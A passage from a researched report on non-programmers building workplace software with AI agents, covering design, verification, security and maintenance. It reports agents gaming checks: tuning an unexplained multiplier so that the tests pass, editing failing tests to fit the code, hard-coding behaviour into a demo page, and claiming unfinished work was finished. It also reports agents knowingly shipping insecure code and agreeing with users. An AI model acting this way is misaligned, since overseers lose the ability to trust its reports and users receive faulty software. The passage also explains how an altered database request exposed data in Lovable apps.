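A page can be accessible and still be confusing or badly arranged. The best-known comparison of AI designs with professional ones is Nielsen Norman Group's *Good from Afar, But Far from Good*, published in October 2025, going by the date on Newsly's repost (2025). The consultancy took a real project, redesigning a profile page for people registered for its online training, and gave it to three kinds of AI tool: design tools that draw static screens, vibe-coding tools that build working prototypes,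 and general chatbots.

Each kind of tool received three prompts. The first described the page and its goals in general terms. The second also specified the components, the visual style and how the page should respond to the user. The third added a photo of a hand sketch, an image of the finished design and a link to the design file. Evaluators then used a set of usability principles to compare the results with the work of the consultancy's own designers.

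More detailed prompts and visual examples improved the results. But the tools were weak at trade-offs, such as deciding what to make most prominent on the page, and they needed a lot of guidance to produce good designs. This puts a domain expert at a disadvantage, because the better prompts contained decisions that a designer had already made. The clinic manager could write something like the first prompt but probably not the second, and couldn't supply a finished design.

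Nielsen Norman Group sells UX training, and it used its own designers' work as the standard. The test relied on expert judgement, so it doesn't show how real users would have done with the different pages. The tools tested are now more than a year old.

Later accounts describe a milder version of the same weakness. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) finds that Claude Design, a tool Anthropic released in 2026 that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, usually produces consistent but generic designs, as if averaged from many good products. Hohn and Loydl, reflecting on their own projects, report that vibe coding produces working but generic results when nobody has defined the users and the standard of quality.

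A generic design may work well for a rota, because nurses have used calendars before and a familiar layout is easier to learn than an original one. A generic design becomes a problem where the clinic differs from the average workplace. For example, a standard calendar starts each day at midnight, which splits a night shift across two days.

### What a person adds to an agent

Two research groups have measured how much a person contributes by comparing agents working alone with agents directed by people. In *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 13 computer-science undergraduates made 22 browser games with an agent. For comparison, the agent built games from the same task descriptions on its own, either from a single prompt or with seven further prompts based on its own ideas for improvement.

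The games made with students scored higher for enjoyment, creativity and style, and even the lowest-scoring ones beat both sets of agent-only games. They had no such advantage in following the task description, where most games got full marks. An agent working alone could therefore meet the stated requirements but did worse on qualities that nobody had specified.

The evidence is thin, however. Two of the researchers rated the games, and they often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students used a median of seven prompts but an average of nearly 13, so some of their games had much more work put into them than the agent-only versions. The pilot study used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and the paper doesn't name the model behind the main comparison.

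*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better-controlled series of 20 experiments with 737 people. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a format in which code describes a drawing. In each round, an instructor looked at the target picture and the latest drawing and said in ordinary words what to change. GPT-5 then wrote the new code. At the start of the next round, a selector chose whether to keep the new drawing or go back to the previous one. This continued for 15 rounds, with people or AI models as instructor and selector. Separate groups of people rated how closely the drawings matched the targets.

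Drawings made under human and AI direction started with about the same ratings. Ratings improved by 23 per cent under human direction but fell under GPT-5. One person directing all 15 rounds did about as well as different people directing in turn. The table shows the average ratings over the last three rounds.

| Instructor | Selector | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
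| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.81 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, so GPT-5 could take over choosing between two drawings without any clear loss. It was much worse at deciding what to change next. People's instructions averaged 18 words and mostly named a change to make, while GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the target in detail. Limiting it to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, which suggests the problem was the content of its instructions.

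GPT-5 was also a poor judge of quality. It rated the drawings much higher than people did. Across all rounds, it rated human-directed and AI-directed drawings about the same, although people saw a clear difference. If this carries over to software, the manager could let an agent choose between two versions of a page but shouldn't rely on it to judge whether the page is good.

Newer models did better, but not consistently. Claude Opus 4.5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-5 and people, though its drawings didn't improve from round to round. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same period, was only slightly better than GPT-5. None of these studies included current leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2, and the human advantage may well be smaller with them. Hu and colleagues expect that a model trained for this kind of drawing could eliminate that advantage.

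These experiments support the first half of Nielsen's argument better than the second. They show that a person who can see the goal gives an agent useful direction even without reading the code. Someone building a personal tool is in that position. But everyone in the drawing task could see the target. When the manager builds for thirty nurses, the target includes what the nurses find clear, which the manager has to learn from them.

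### Whether cheap prototypes lead to better tools

The most hopeful reply is that agents make it much easier to find out what works for users. According to UX Tigers, Nielsen's website, a team that can build a version in hours can try more versions with users in the same time, which should improve the design. Users also give better feedback on a working prototype than on a drawing. The manager could build one rota page organised by day and another by nurse, then let staff try both before choosing.

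Adobe Design's *Unexpected lessons from an AI-assisted prototyping experiment* describes how a designer, a product manager and three engineers built two features for Adobe's Firefly in eight business days. The designer used AI tools to write parts of the interface in the product's own code. Problems with timing and unusual cases came up earlier than they would have with drawings. Accessibility also became easier, because the designer could test contrast and keyboard focus in the working interface. But the designer relied more on colleagues than before, and the engineers set the guardrails that made the fast changes possible. A domain expert working alone would not have that help. There was also no comparison team, so the account can't show that the features turned out better than they would have under the old process.

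Designers can make more versions without having more contact with users. In a survey by the training company Designlab, 38.4 per cent of designers said they produced more design variations per project, up from 21.2 per cent a year earlier. They used AI less for testing and for accessibility. This fits the weak-link argument, since making versions now takes little effort while watching people use them still takes time. In his 2026 newsletter, Nielsen writes that the bottleneck in design has moved from producing options to judging them. He also warns that a polished prototype can tempt designers to skip the early thinking about structure and the order of steps.

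AI may make the testing cheaper too. Nielsen describes a service called Outset, whose AI can now watch what test users do on screen as well as listen to what they say. He expects people to run more tests if they are cheaper, but still advises having a person review some of the recordings.

None of these sources measures whether more rounds of prototyping make a domain expert's tool easier for colleagues to use. The controlled studies don't test such tools. Researchers wrote the prompts for the 90 websites, Nielsen Norman Group used its own design project, the game makers were computer-science students, and the remaining experiments were about drawings of animals. The teacher in Bucharest shared her school-trips app with colleagues, but the papers about it focus on faults and repairs. So it remains unknown how usable experts' shared tools are, and how much a designer would improve them. A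 useful trial would have experts build tools for their own workplaces, give a randomly chosen half of the experts a designer's help, and time colleagues using the tools for ordinary tasks.

The clinic manager has one advantage over most software teams, because the users work in the same building. Nielsen suggests testing with just one or two people at a time while the prototype is still changing. The manager could ask two nurses who had no part in the project to find their next shift and request a swap on their own phones. Two people won't find every problem. On the same meal planner, one blind tester reported twice as many problems as another, so it makes sense to test again with different nurses after each round of changes. The manager should also wait before helping, as Huq and colleagues did with their testers, to see where each nurse gets stuck.

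## Checking that a tool is correct and secure

Watching nurses use the rota program shows whether they can find their shifts, but not whether the shifts are right or who else can read them. If the program gives someone an early shift straight after a late one, the manager can see the mistake on the rota. Other faults leave every page looking normal. The database may send data to people who haven't logged in. The code sent to each visitor's browser may contain a key, a kind of password that lets the program use a paid service. Or the program may work well for one person but stall when thirty nurses open it in the minute after a new rota comes out. Knowing the work helps a great deal in spotting wrong results, but it hardly helps in finding these hidden faults.

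### A wrong calculation that passed its tests

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a well-documented case of an expert catching a wrong result. The expert spent 12 working days supervising Claude Code as it wrote CLAX-PT, a cosmology program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent could test its numbers against the output of an established program that did the same calculation. Late in the project, seven of the nine outputs matched and two were off by 1 to 2 per cent. The agent added a multiplier to one term of a formula, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine errors below 1 per cent. The tests passed, and the agent saved the change.

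Nguyen, a physicist, asked what the multiplier 0.27 stood for in the theory. The agent confirmed that the number appeared nowhere in the established program and had no derivation. It had tuned the number to one set of assumptions about the universe, and under any others the predictions would have been wrong. Setting the multiplier to zero raised some errors above 1 per cent, which showed that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The proper fix took three lines and no tuned numbers. Nguyen's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated 0.27 as an ordinary parameter.

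In the clinic, the equivalent would be a program that makes last March's hours match the payroll by adding 16 minutes to every night shift. The manager would know that no contract includes those minutes, but would first have to discover that the program added them. Nguyen could follow the code and its formulas. A manager who can't would have to ask the agent to list every number it used and its source.

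The agent solved 10 of the project's 15 recorded problems alone, but it spent 33 of 57 sessions adjusting numbers within a design that couldn't represent the physics. A general request to reconsider the design didn't help, but once Nguyen named the missing physical effect, the agent rebuilt that part in one session. This is a single project, and the person who supervised it also classified the problems. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so we can't tell from the record how often a physicist's judgement would have been worse than the agent's.

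Agents need less help when every step has its own check. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) reports that once an agent had completed one particle-physics calculation, it could finish similar ones in hours with little effort from the user. The rota is an intermediate case because the manager can check total hours exactly but has to judge whether the weekends are fair.

### Who checks the code

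*From Prompting to Verification*, by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, reports a survey of 162 people who use vibe coding, split equally among non-developers, novices and professional developers. The groups were similarly aware of the risks. For example, all three tended to agree that AI-written code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when it runs. They differed more in how they responded to those risks. About 45 per cent of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to give up on a fault because they couldn't understand the code.

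The difference between the groups is smaller than it sounds. More than half of the professionals don't always check, and the groups didn't differ significantly on five of the seven checking habits in the survey, including running code without looking at it first. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much each person used AI tools and how much they coded without them, group no longer predicted how often people checked. People who coded more without AI checked more often, so practice may matter more than being a professional.

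All of this is self-reported, and "checking" can mean anything from reading every line to clicking through the pages. Professionals may feel more pressure to claim good habits. The questions about risk were general, so people could agree that AI-written code is fragile without knowing that a database needs access rules.

### What passing tests can hide

Someone who can't read code may rely on the agent's report that all tests passed, but even a large number of passing tests doesn't show that a program is correct. *spectroxide* (2026), a paper about another cosmology program, describes 375 tests that missed a systematic error because their expected answers came from the program's own output. The agent also tended to change failing tests to fit the code. Working out the expected answers independently limited this.

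Even correct tests can mislead. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a working data table, with features such as sorting and resizable columns. The agents had to rebuild it as a library, a package of parts that other programs can reuse. A library can be tested only through a page that uses it, so the researchers ran their 222 tests on a demonstration page. The agents couldn't read the tests, but in 12 of the 18 runs they could run them and see which failed.

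In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents had access to the tests, but one never used them and its library passed 161. The remaining 11 runs passed 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent had written some of the behaviour into the demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the library's column-resizing code in one of these seven, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Another run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's final message described the parts as finished.

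A correct library would have passed every test, but the tests didn't cover the most important part of the request. In half of the runs with tests, the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In those runs, Opus 4.7 built a proper library every time, but GPT-5.5 didn't in either of the runs where it used the tests. Ma and colleagues studied only one task and two models, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

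The clinic manager might ask for one set of rest rules that every page of the rota program uses. If the tests cover only the rota page, the agent could put the rules only there and still pass. Two nurses could then use the swap page to arrange a late shift followed by an early one, which the rules forbid. The manager can catch this by trying such a swap, without reading any code.

Trying the finished program also catches more basic failures. In *Everything but the Software*, Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) describe a project in which agents completed 47 tasks in five days with passing checks, but Servera Bondroit couldn't sign in to the finished program. In their separate experiment with a small program, permission boundaries were among the main failures. One view that was meant to be read-only refused to open a case but still let the user approve handing it over. Someone clicking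 through the program would probably have tried to open the case, seen the refusal and assumed that the restriction worked.

### The missing rule in apps built with Lovable

A missing access rule can be harder to find than that, as it was in 2025 in apps built on the vibe-coding platform Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how the problem was found. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

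Many Lovable apps keep their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The page in a visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database, along with a key that is public by design. The database therefore has to use row-level security rules to limit which rows each person can see. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives a typical example, `user_id = auth.uid()`. Under this rule, people can read a row only if the user ID stored in it matches the account they are logged in to.

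Without the rule, the app still seems to work, because a nurse's page requests only that nurse's shifts. But anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can copy the request, change it to cover every row, and receive the whole table. Palmer did this on Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites, and got the email addresses of about 500 users.

Palmer and a colleague then ran a script that tried the same change on 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It found that 170 of them, about 10 per cent, had inadequate rules, which exposed phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. The script checked only home pages, so it would have missed data that appears after a login. Two months later, Linkable had rules for logged-in users, but a request that left out the login details got past them. Palmer used such a request to add a record marked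 "paid" without paying.

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether it was correct, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed. Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own and holds that customers are responsible for protecting their apps' data, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. This is a lot to expect of customers, because they may not know that the rules exist.

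Supabase has since changed its default settings. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, reports that since 30 October 2026 browsers can no longer reach new tables unless the builder allows it. Forgetting a step now produces an empty page, which the manager will notice. But existing tables keep their old settings, and an agent asked to fix the empty page could still open the table to everyone.

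### How many apps expose data

KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm that worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt, found 159,041 Lovable projects in a web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. On a first visit without a login, 24,664 of them sent database records to the browser, and in 7,403 cases the records included email addresses.

The larger number includes data that is meant to be public, such as a shop's price list, so it isn't a count of leaks. The 7,403 apps with email addresses, about 21 per cent of those examined, are a better guide, although some of the addresses may be public contact details. Both numbers leave out data that only an altered request would reveal. The 21 per cent share is twice what Palmer found, but the methods differ too much for the comparison to show that the problem has grown.

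UpGuard, another security firm, tested about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. It found 16,326 with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of these held personal data, according to Abbi Labs. UpGuard chose sites by their database, so people probably wrote some of them by hand, although Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, reported more than 16,000 open databases under a headline about AI-built apps. Professionals also leave such gaps. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports 1,748 working keys exposed across ten million popular websites, for an average of 12 months.

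A less certain count comes from the security firm Red Access, which found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. One was a hospital app, much like the clinic's, with staff schedules, patient complaints and summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that about 5,000 of the items contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, citing WIRED, reports that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no access controls and that close to 2,000 of them seemed to expose private data. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access hadn't given them the apps' addresses, and Replit's chief executive said that users choose whether an app is public. But some of the tools made apps public by default, which a first-time builder could easily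 miss.

### Whether agents can do the security review

An agent can draw on far more security knowledge than the clinic manager has, so the manager could ask one to look for these faults. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) provide some of the best evidence on how well this works in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They randomly selected 200 live web apps from open-source projects that AI had written almost entirely. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot then each audited every app twice, using a different set of security guidance each time.

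The auditors produced 11,150 reports, or about 56 per app. After the researchers merged duplicates and removed faults that AI hadn't introduced, 2,125 remained. Another agent traced each suspected fault through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live app, which cut the list to 1,287. Two human experts confirmed 1,186 of these (92 per cent), or about six per app. A manager who saw only the auditors' reports would have little idea which of the 56 or so per app mattered, but agents can do much of the sorting as well as the searching.

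The auditors also seem to miss few flaws. They found 95.7 per cent of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app, though the models may have seen many of those flaws in training. Two outside researchers independently reviewed 20 of the real apps and found nothing that the auditors had missed, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to 15 per cent. The whole process took an average of about 40 minutes of computing per app.

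The audit found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 apps, and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Even the smallest apps averaged two each. Deng and colleagues had no comparable set of hand-written apps, so these figures don't show that AI-written apps are less secure than others. More than half of the vulnerabilities were failures to meet requirements that the user hadn't stated, such as checking permissions on the server. In one app, the agent had left a note to finish the password check later, and the app let people in without it. The manager could have found that fault by typing a wrong password.

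The results were less encouraging when the agent that wrote the code also had to keep it secure. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They changed one thing at a time between setups and ran each setup three times per vulnerability. The table shows how often the vulnerabilities came back.

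| Setup | Fault came back (% of runs) |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert prompt | 25.7 |
| Same, plus a request to review the changes | 23.8 |
| Same, plus a request for production-ready code | 11.0 |
| Same, plus a security Skill | 11.9 |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7 |
| Short prompt, weaker model | 39.5 |
| Short prompt, stronger model | 26.2 |

Asking the agent to review its changes made almost no difference, but asking for production-ready code or adding security guidance more than halved the rate. Detailed technical instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. This helps domain experts, who can ask for code that is "ready for production" without knowing how to write a technical prompt. The stronger GPT-5.6 model did no better than the standard one, so better models alone may not solve the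 problem, although newer ones are now available.

In about a fifth of the runs where the fault returned, the agent recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. In 22 per cent of cases, the same setup produced both secure and insecure results, so one secure result doesn't show that a setup is reliably secure.

A separate audit therefore seems better than asking agents to double-check their work. The wording of the request matters too. *spectroxide* reports that agents tend to agree with the user, which makes them poor at finding errors in code the user hopes is right. They became more useful as reviewers when the user wanted the code to be wrong, because they then looked for faults. This approach will probably also produce more false alarms, so each reported fault needs a test.

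An auditor can't work out the clinic's policy from the code, though. If the program lets the deputy read sick notes, that could be a leak or what the manager wants. The manager could write a short list of who may see and change what, then have a separate agent try to break each rule as a nurse, as the deputy and without logging in. Nobody has yet measured how well this works for people who can't program.

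Deng and colleagues found that no setup prevented every fault, and they advise treating generated apps as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users. That seems too strict for a rota that stays on the manager's laptop, where strangers can't send requests to the database. For a program that puts thirty nurses' sick notes online, it would be reasonable to pay a security specialist for a few hours' work, even if an automated audit finds no problems.

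## Changing agent-written code over time

A program in use needs changes because everything around it changes, not because its code wears out. If the clinic manager ran the rota program again in five years, on the same computer with the same database and browser, it would behave exactly as it does today. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) quotes an international standard that defines maintainability as how easily people can improve software, correct it, or adapt it to a new environment or new requirements.

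The clinic would soon need all of these. Nurses may ask to swap half a shift, or a new contract may change the rest periods. The program also depends on components that other people write and update on their own schedule. For instance, Supabase's new default settings can leave an empty page when someone adds one to an older program. Someone may also discover a security flaw in a component the program has used for a year, so that attackers know a way in even though the code hasn't changed.

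An agent can make most of these changes. But each time, it has to start from code that it or another agent wrote earlier.

### Technical debt

Technical debt is future work created by a change that meets today's need. Suppose the manager asks for a page that adds up each nurse's hours. A long day lasts 12 hours, so the agent writes the number 12 into the page. Later it does the same in the overtime warning and the payroll file, and everything works. Then the clinic shortens the long day to 11.5 hours. If the program kept the length in one place, this would be a single edit. The agent now has to find all three copies, and if it misses the one in the payroll file, the clinic will overpay by half an hour for each long day.

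Taking on debt can be sensible. If the clinic had stopped using the program before the long day changed, the three copies would have caused no problems. But testing the current features can't reveal this kind of debt, because those features work. Two experiments from 2026 therefore measured it by having agents make the next change.

### Building on human code and on agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CodeThread, which starts with benchmark tasks based on real software projects. Each task includes a reported issue, the project's code from before developers resolved it, and tests that show whether a solution works. The researchers emptied the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test that the human code passed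 and did not already resolve the issue. An agent then tackled the issue twice, starting once from the human version and once from the agent's version.

The experiment drew on 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The table covers the 406 tasks for which all four models had produced a usable version. It shows the percentage-point change in success rate when the agent started from agent-written code.

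| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the average drop across all tasks was about 5.5 points. Some individual figures mean little because they rest on few tasks. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench, for example, amounts to two of the 16 shared tasks. GLM's drop of 13.1 points is more reliable because it rests on about 260 tasks, many of which required changes to several files. The average drop was largest for restructuring existing code (8.2 points) and smallest for fixing bugs (4.1 points).

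To find out why, Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which the agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, which was the human-written one in 65 per cent of cases. None of four standard measures of the inherited code's length and complexity, such as the number of separate paths through a function, predicted which version would lead to success. But the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors.

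In the rota program, a developer's code might stop with an error if someone enters a staff number that doesn't exist, while an agent's code might return an empty list of shifts. Both versions pass tests that use only real staff numbers. If the manager asks a year later for a feature that offers spare shifts to anyone with an empty week, the agent's version would treat a mistyped number as a nurse who is free.

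These changes explain only part of the gap. When agents failed after altering input checks or error handling, an AI judge could trace the failure to the alteration in only about a fifth of cases. The study ran each combination only once.

### When the inherited code is already broken

CodeThread excludes every case in which the agent's first piece of work broke something. The clinic manager couldn't exclude those cases, and might keep adding features to a faulty program for months. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, consists of 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Without seeing the tests, an agent did the second and third tasks of each sequence twice, starting once from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own.

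The experiment ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, and produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier work, and their success rate was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap widened from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

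The loss was larger when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which agents met this stricter standard.

| The agent's own earlier work | Pairs of tasks | Starting from developers' work | Starting from its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

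The overall loss is 14.0 points, all of it from the middle row. Part of this loss follows from the definition of success, because if an earlier test already fails, the agent must also repair a fault that nobody mentioned to meet the standard. But the faults also hindered the new work. Even counting only the new task, agents succeeded 7.6 points less often in these cases. When their earlier work passed every test, agents did as well starting from their own code as from the developers'. After the researchers removed tasks that earlier changes had already solved, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agents' own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

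In one project, Claude Code with the DeepSeek model had to add a way to read a document from a piece of text. Its code split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which broke the feature. The next task was to accept text in a second place. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty method and failed again.

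### Why the two experiments disagree about the cause

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both found an average loss of about five and a half points on the new task. In CodeThread, the loss occurred even though the agent's code had passed every available test, whereas SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss from such code.

The results of SWE-Maintain and CodeThread conflict less than they seem to. For the new task alone, SWE-Maintain's confidence interval includes a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points. CodeThread also used older models, and its largest losses were on large changes, whereas the typical change in SWE-Maintain involved 17 lines in one file. Tests can miss the altered input checks that Patel and colleagues found, so code that passes them may still differ in ways that affect later changes.

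Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developer had made a general fix for the whole file, but the agent repaired only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The project's later code relied on the developer's general fix, and it failed eight of ten tests when added to the agent's version.

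Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin add that Pan and colleagues selected cases with sound code rather than creating them by repairing broken code. Agents probably produce sound code more often in easier projects, so the 14 points do not predict how much a builder would gain by fixing every failure before moving on.

### A builder without tests

In both experiments, hidden tests distinguished working code from broken code after the agent had finished. A manager without tests can't tell them apart this way. In SWE-Maintain, two thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed an earlier test, and such a program can look finished. The manager would ask for the next feature, the agent might build it on the faulty code, and an error could appear months later on a page that nobody had changed.

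Two thirds is probably too high an estimate for the clinic, because in about a quarter of the failures the agent's code lacked a name or a form of input that the developers' tests expected. A nurse using the program might never notice the omission. But in more than a third of the failures, the code ran and gave wrong results.

Pan and colleagues advise keeping the tests for earlier tasks and running all of them after every change. The manager can do this without reading code, by saving each acceptance test, such as the Saturday night when Ben calls in sick, and having the agent rerun the whole collection after each request. Since agents sometimes change a failing test to fit the code, the manager should keep a separate copy of the expected answers.

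Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin tested similar protections with models from late 2026: Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT 6.1 Sol. In 315 runs, agents added ten features one after another to a small case-management program. The system threw away any step that failed, and agents couldn't edit tests once it had accepted them. Only one run ended with a previously working feature broken.

This is a far better record than SWE-Maintain's, but the protections, the newer models and the simpler program could all have contributed. No group worked without the protections, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other two. The result is still a reason not to assume that SWE-Maintain's failure rates, which come from cheaper or older models, apply to the leading models of December 2026.

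The protections also blocked some necessary changes. In many GPT 6.1 Sol runs, the agent had written an early test that allowed only a fixed list of actions in one part of the program. The ninth feature needed a new action there, but the agent couldn't change the test. Only 43 of that model's 105 runs passed all the feature tests. Someone must therefore be able to decide when a rule in a collection of old cases no longer applies.

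After the tenth feature, the agents received an unexpected request to extend the program's permissions to regional teams. Sonnet met it without breaking earlier features in 103 of 105 runs, but Gemini did so in only 48. Gemini's programs typically blocked the forbidden actions that existed when the agent wrote the check, but allowed new ones added later. In the clinic, a rule that students may not add or delete shifts works until someone adds a swap button, which students can then use. A rule that students may only read the rota would have blocked them from using the new button.

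### Repeated extension

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) removed the protections and chose requests that strain early design decisions. Their benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At every stage, the agent extends its own program in a fresh session, without seeing any tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python code. The next stage adds two more languages, and the last adds another three. An agent that assumed Python throughout has to rewrite much of the tool twice. The clinic would face a similar rewrite if it added a second location to a data model built for one.

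None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 per cent of stages. This standard is strict because each stage repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1 per cent of stages without the repeated tests, and 66.8 per cent when only the tests of the main functions counted. Its programs usually did the main job but failed to handle errors and unusual cases.

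The study also measured how the code changed. Its main measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. The complexity of each function *f* is

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

CC is the number of separate paths through the function, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs because agents tended to add new logic to existing functions. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end.

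Erosion averaged 0.68 across all stages of the agents' programs, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects. It also rose in 53 per cent of the human projects. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but each of those steps adds a whole new feature, while a step in a human project is a commit that may change a few lines.

Telling agents to avoid bloated code, or to plan first, made the code tidier from the start but generally didn't stop the decline, and it didn't make the programs work better. With instructions against bloat, erosion in GPT 5.5's code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent.

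Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin also found little benefit from cleaning up code. Some of their agents spent an extra session cleaning up after each feature. This removed every overcomplicated function and roughly doubled the cost, but the later request didn't become consistently cheaper or more likely to succeed. Gemini met that request in 8 of 21 runs after clean-up sessions and in 16 of 21 after sessions that only reviewed the code and left notes. The researchers compared many such pairs, so this difference could be chance. Together with the evidence from CodeThread, these results suggest that a manager would do better to spend money checking what the program does than making its code neater, at least while agents make the changes and the program is small.

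### What happens in real projects

Complexity is a greater concern in larger projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity rose by about 42 per cent and warnings from an automatic code checker by about 30 per cent, and both were still above their old levels half a year after adoption.

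Most of the increase came from the projects having more code. After the researchers accounted for size and activity, the effect on warnings disappeared, but complexity was still about 9 per cent higher. Projects whose complexity or warnings had risen added fewer lines the following month. He and colleagues conclude that the accumulated debt slowed them down, though a project may also add fewer lines because it needs fewer.

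The study uses a settings file to date each project's adoption of Cursor, so it doesn't show how much anyone used the tool, and the other projects may have used different AI tools. The models of that period were also much weaker than today's. The study remains some of the best evidence on debt in real projects, but it is weak evidence of how fast debt builds up with an agent from late 2026.

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 popular projects, each for at least six months. People made 83 per cent of the later commits to the agent-created files and 93 per cent of those to the human-created files.

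The 83 per cent is best read as the share of changes saved under people's names. The researchers identified agents by account name, so if a developer had an agent make a change and then saved it under their own name, it counted as a person's. They also left out OpenAI's Codex, whose work they couldn't tell apart from its users'. The figure therefore doesn't establish that agents can't maintain their own code, though it does show that few projects had left maintenance to agents working alone.

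The agents' files received about half as many commits as the human files in the first month, although the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. New features were the most common change to the agents' files, at 22 per cent. Bug fixes made up 12 per cent of changes, compared with 17 per cent for human files. These differences could mean that the agents' code was sound, but Sawada and colleagues also suggest that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may hardly be in use.

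### When other people change AI-assisted code

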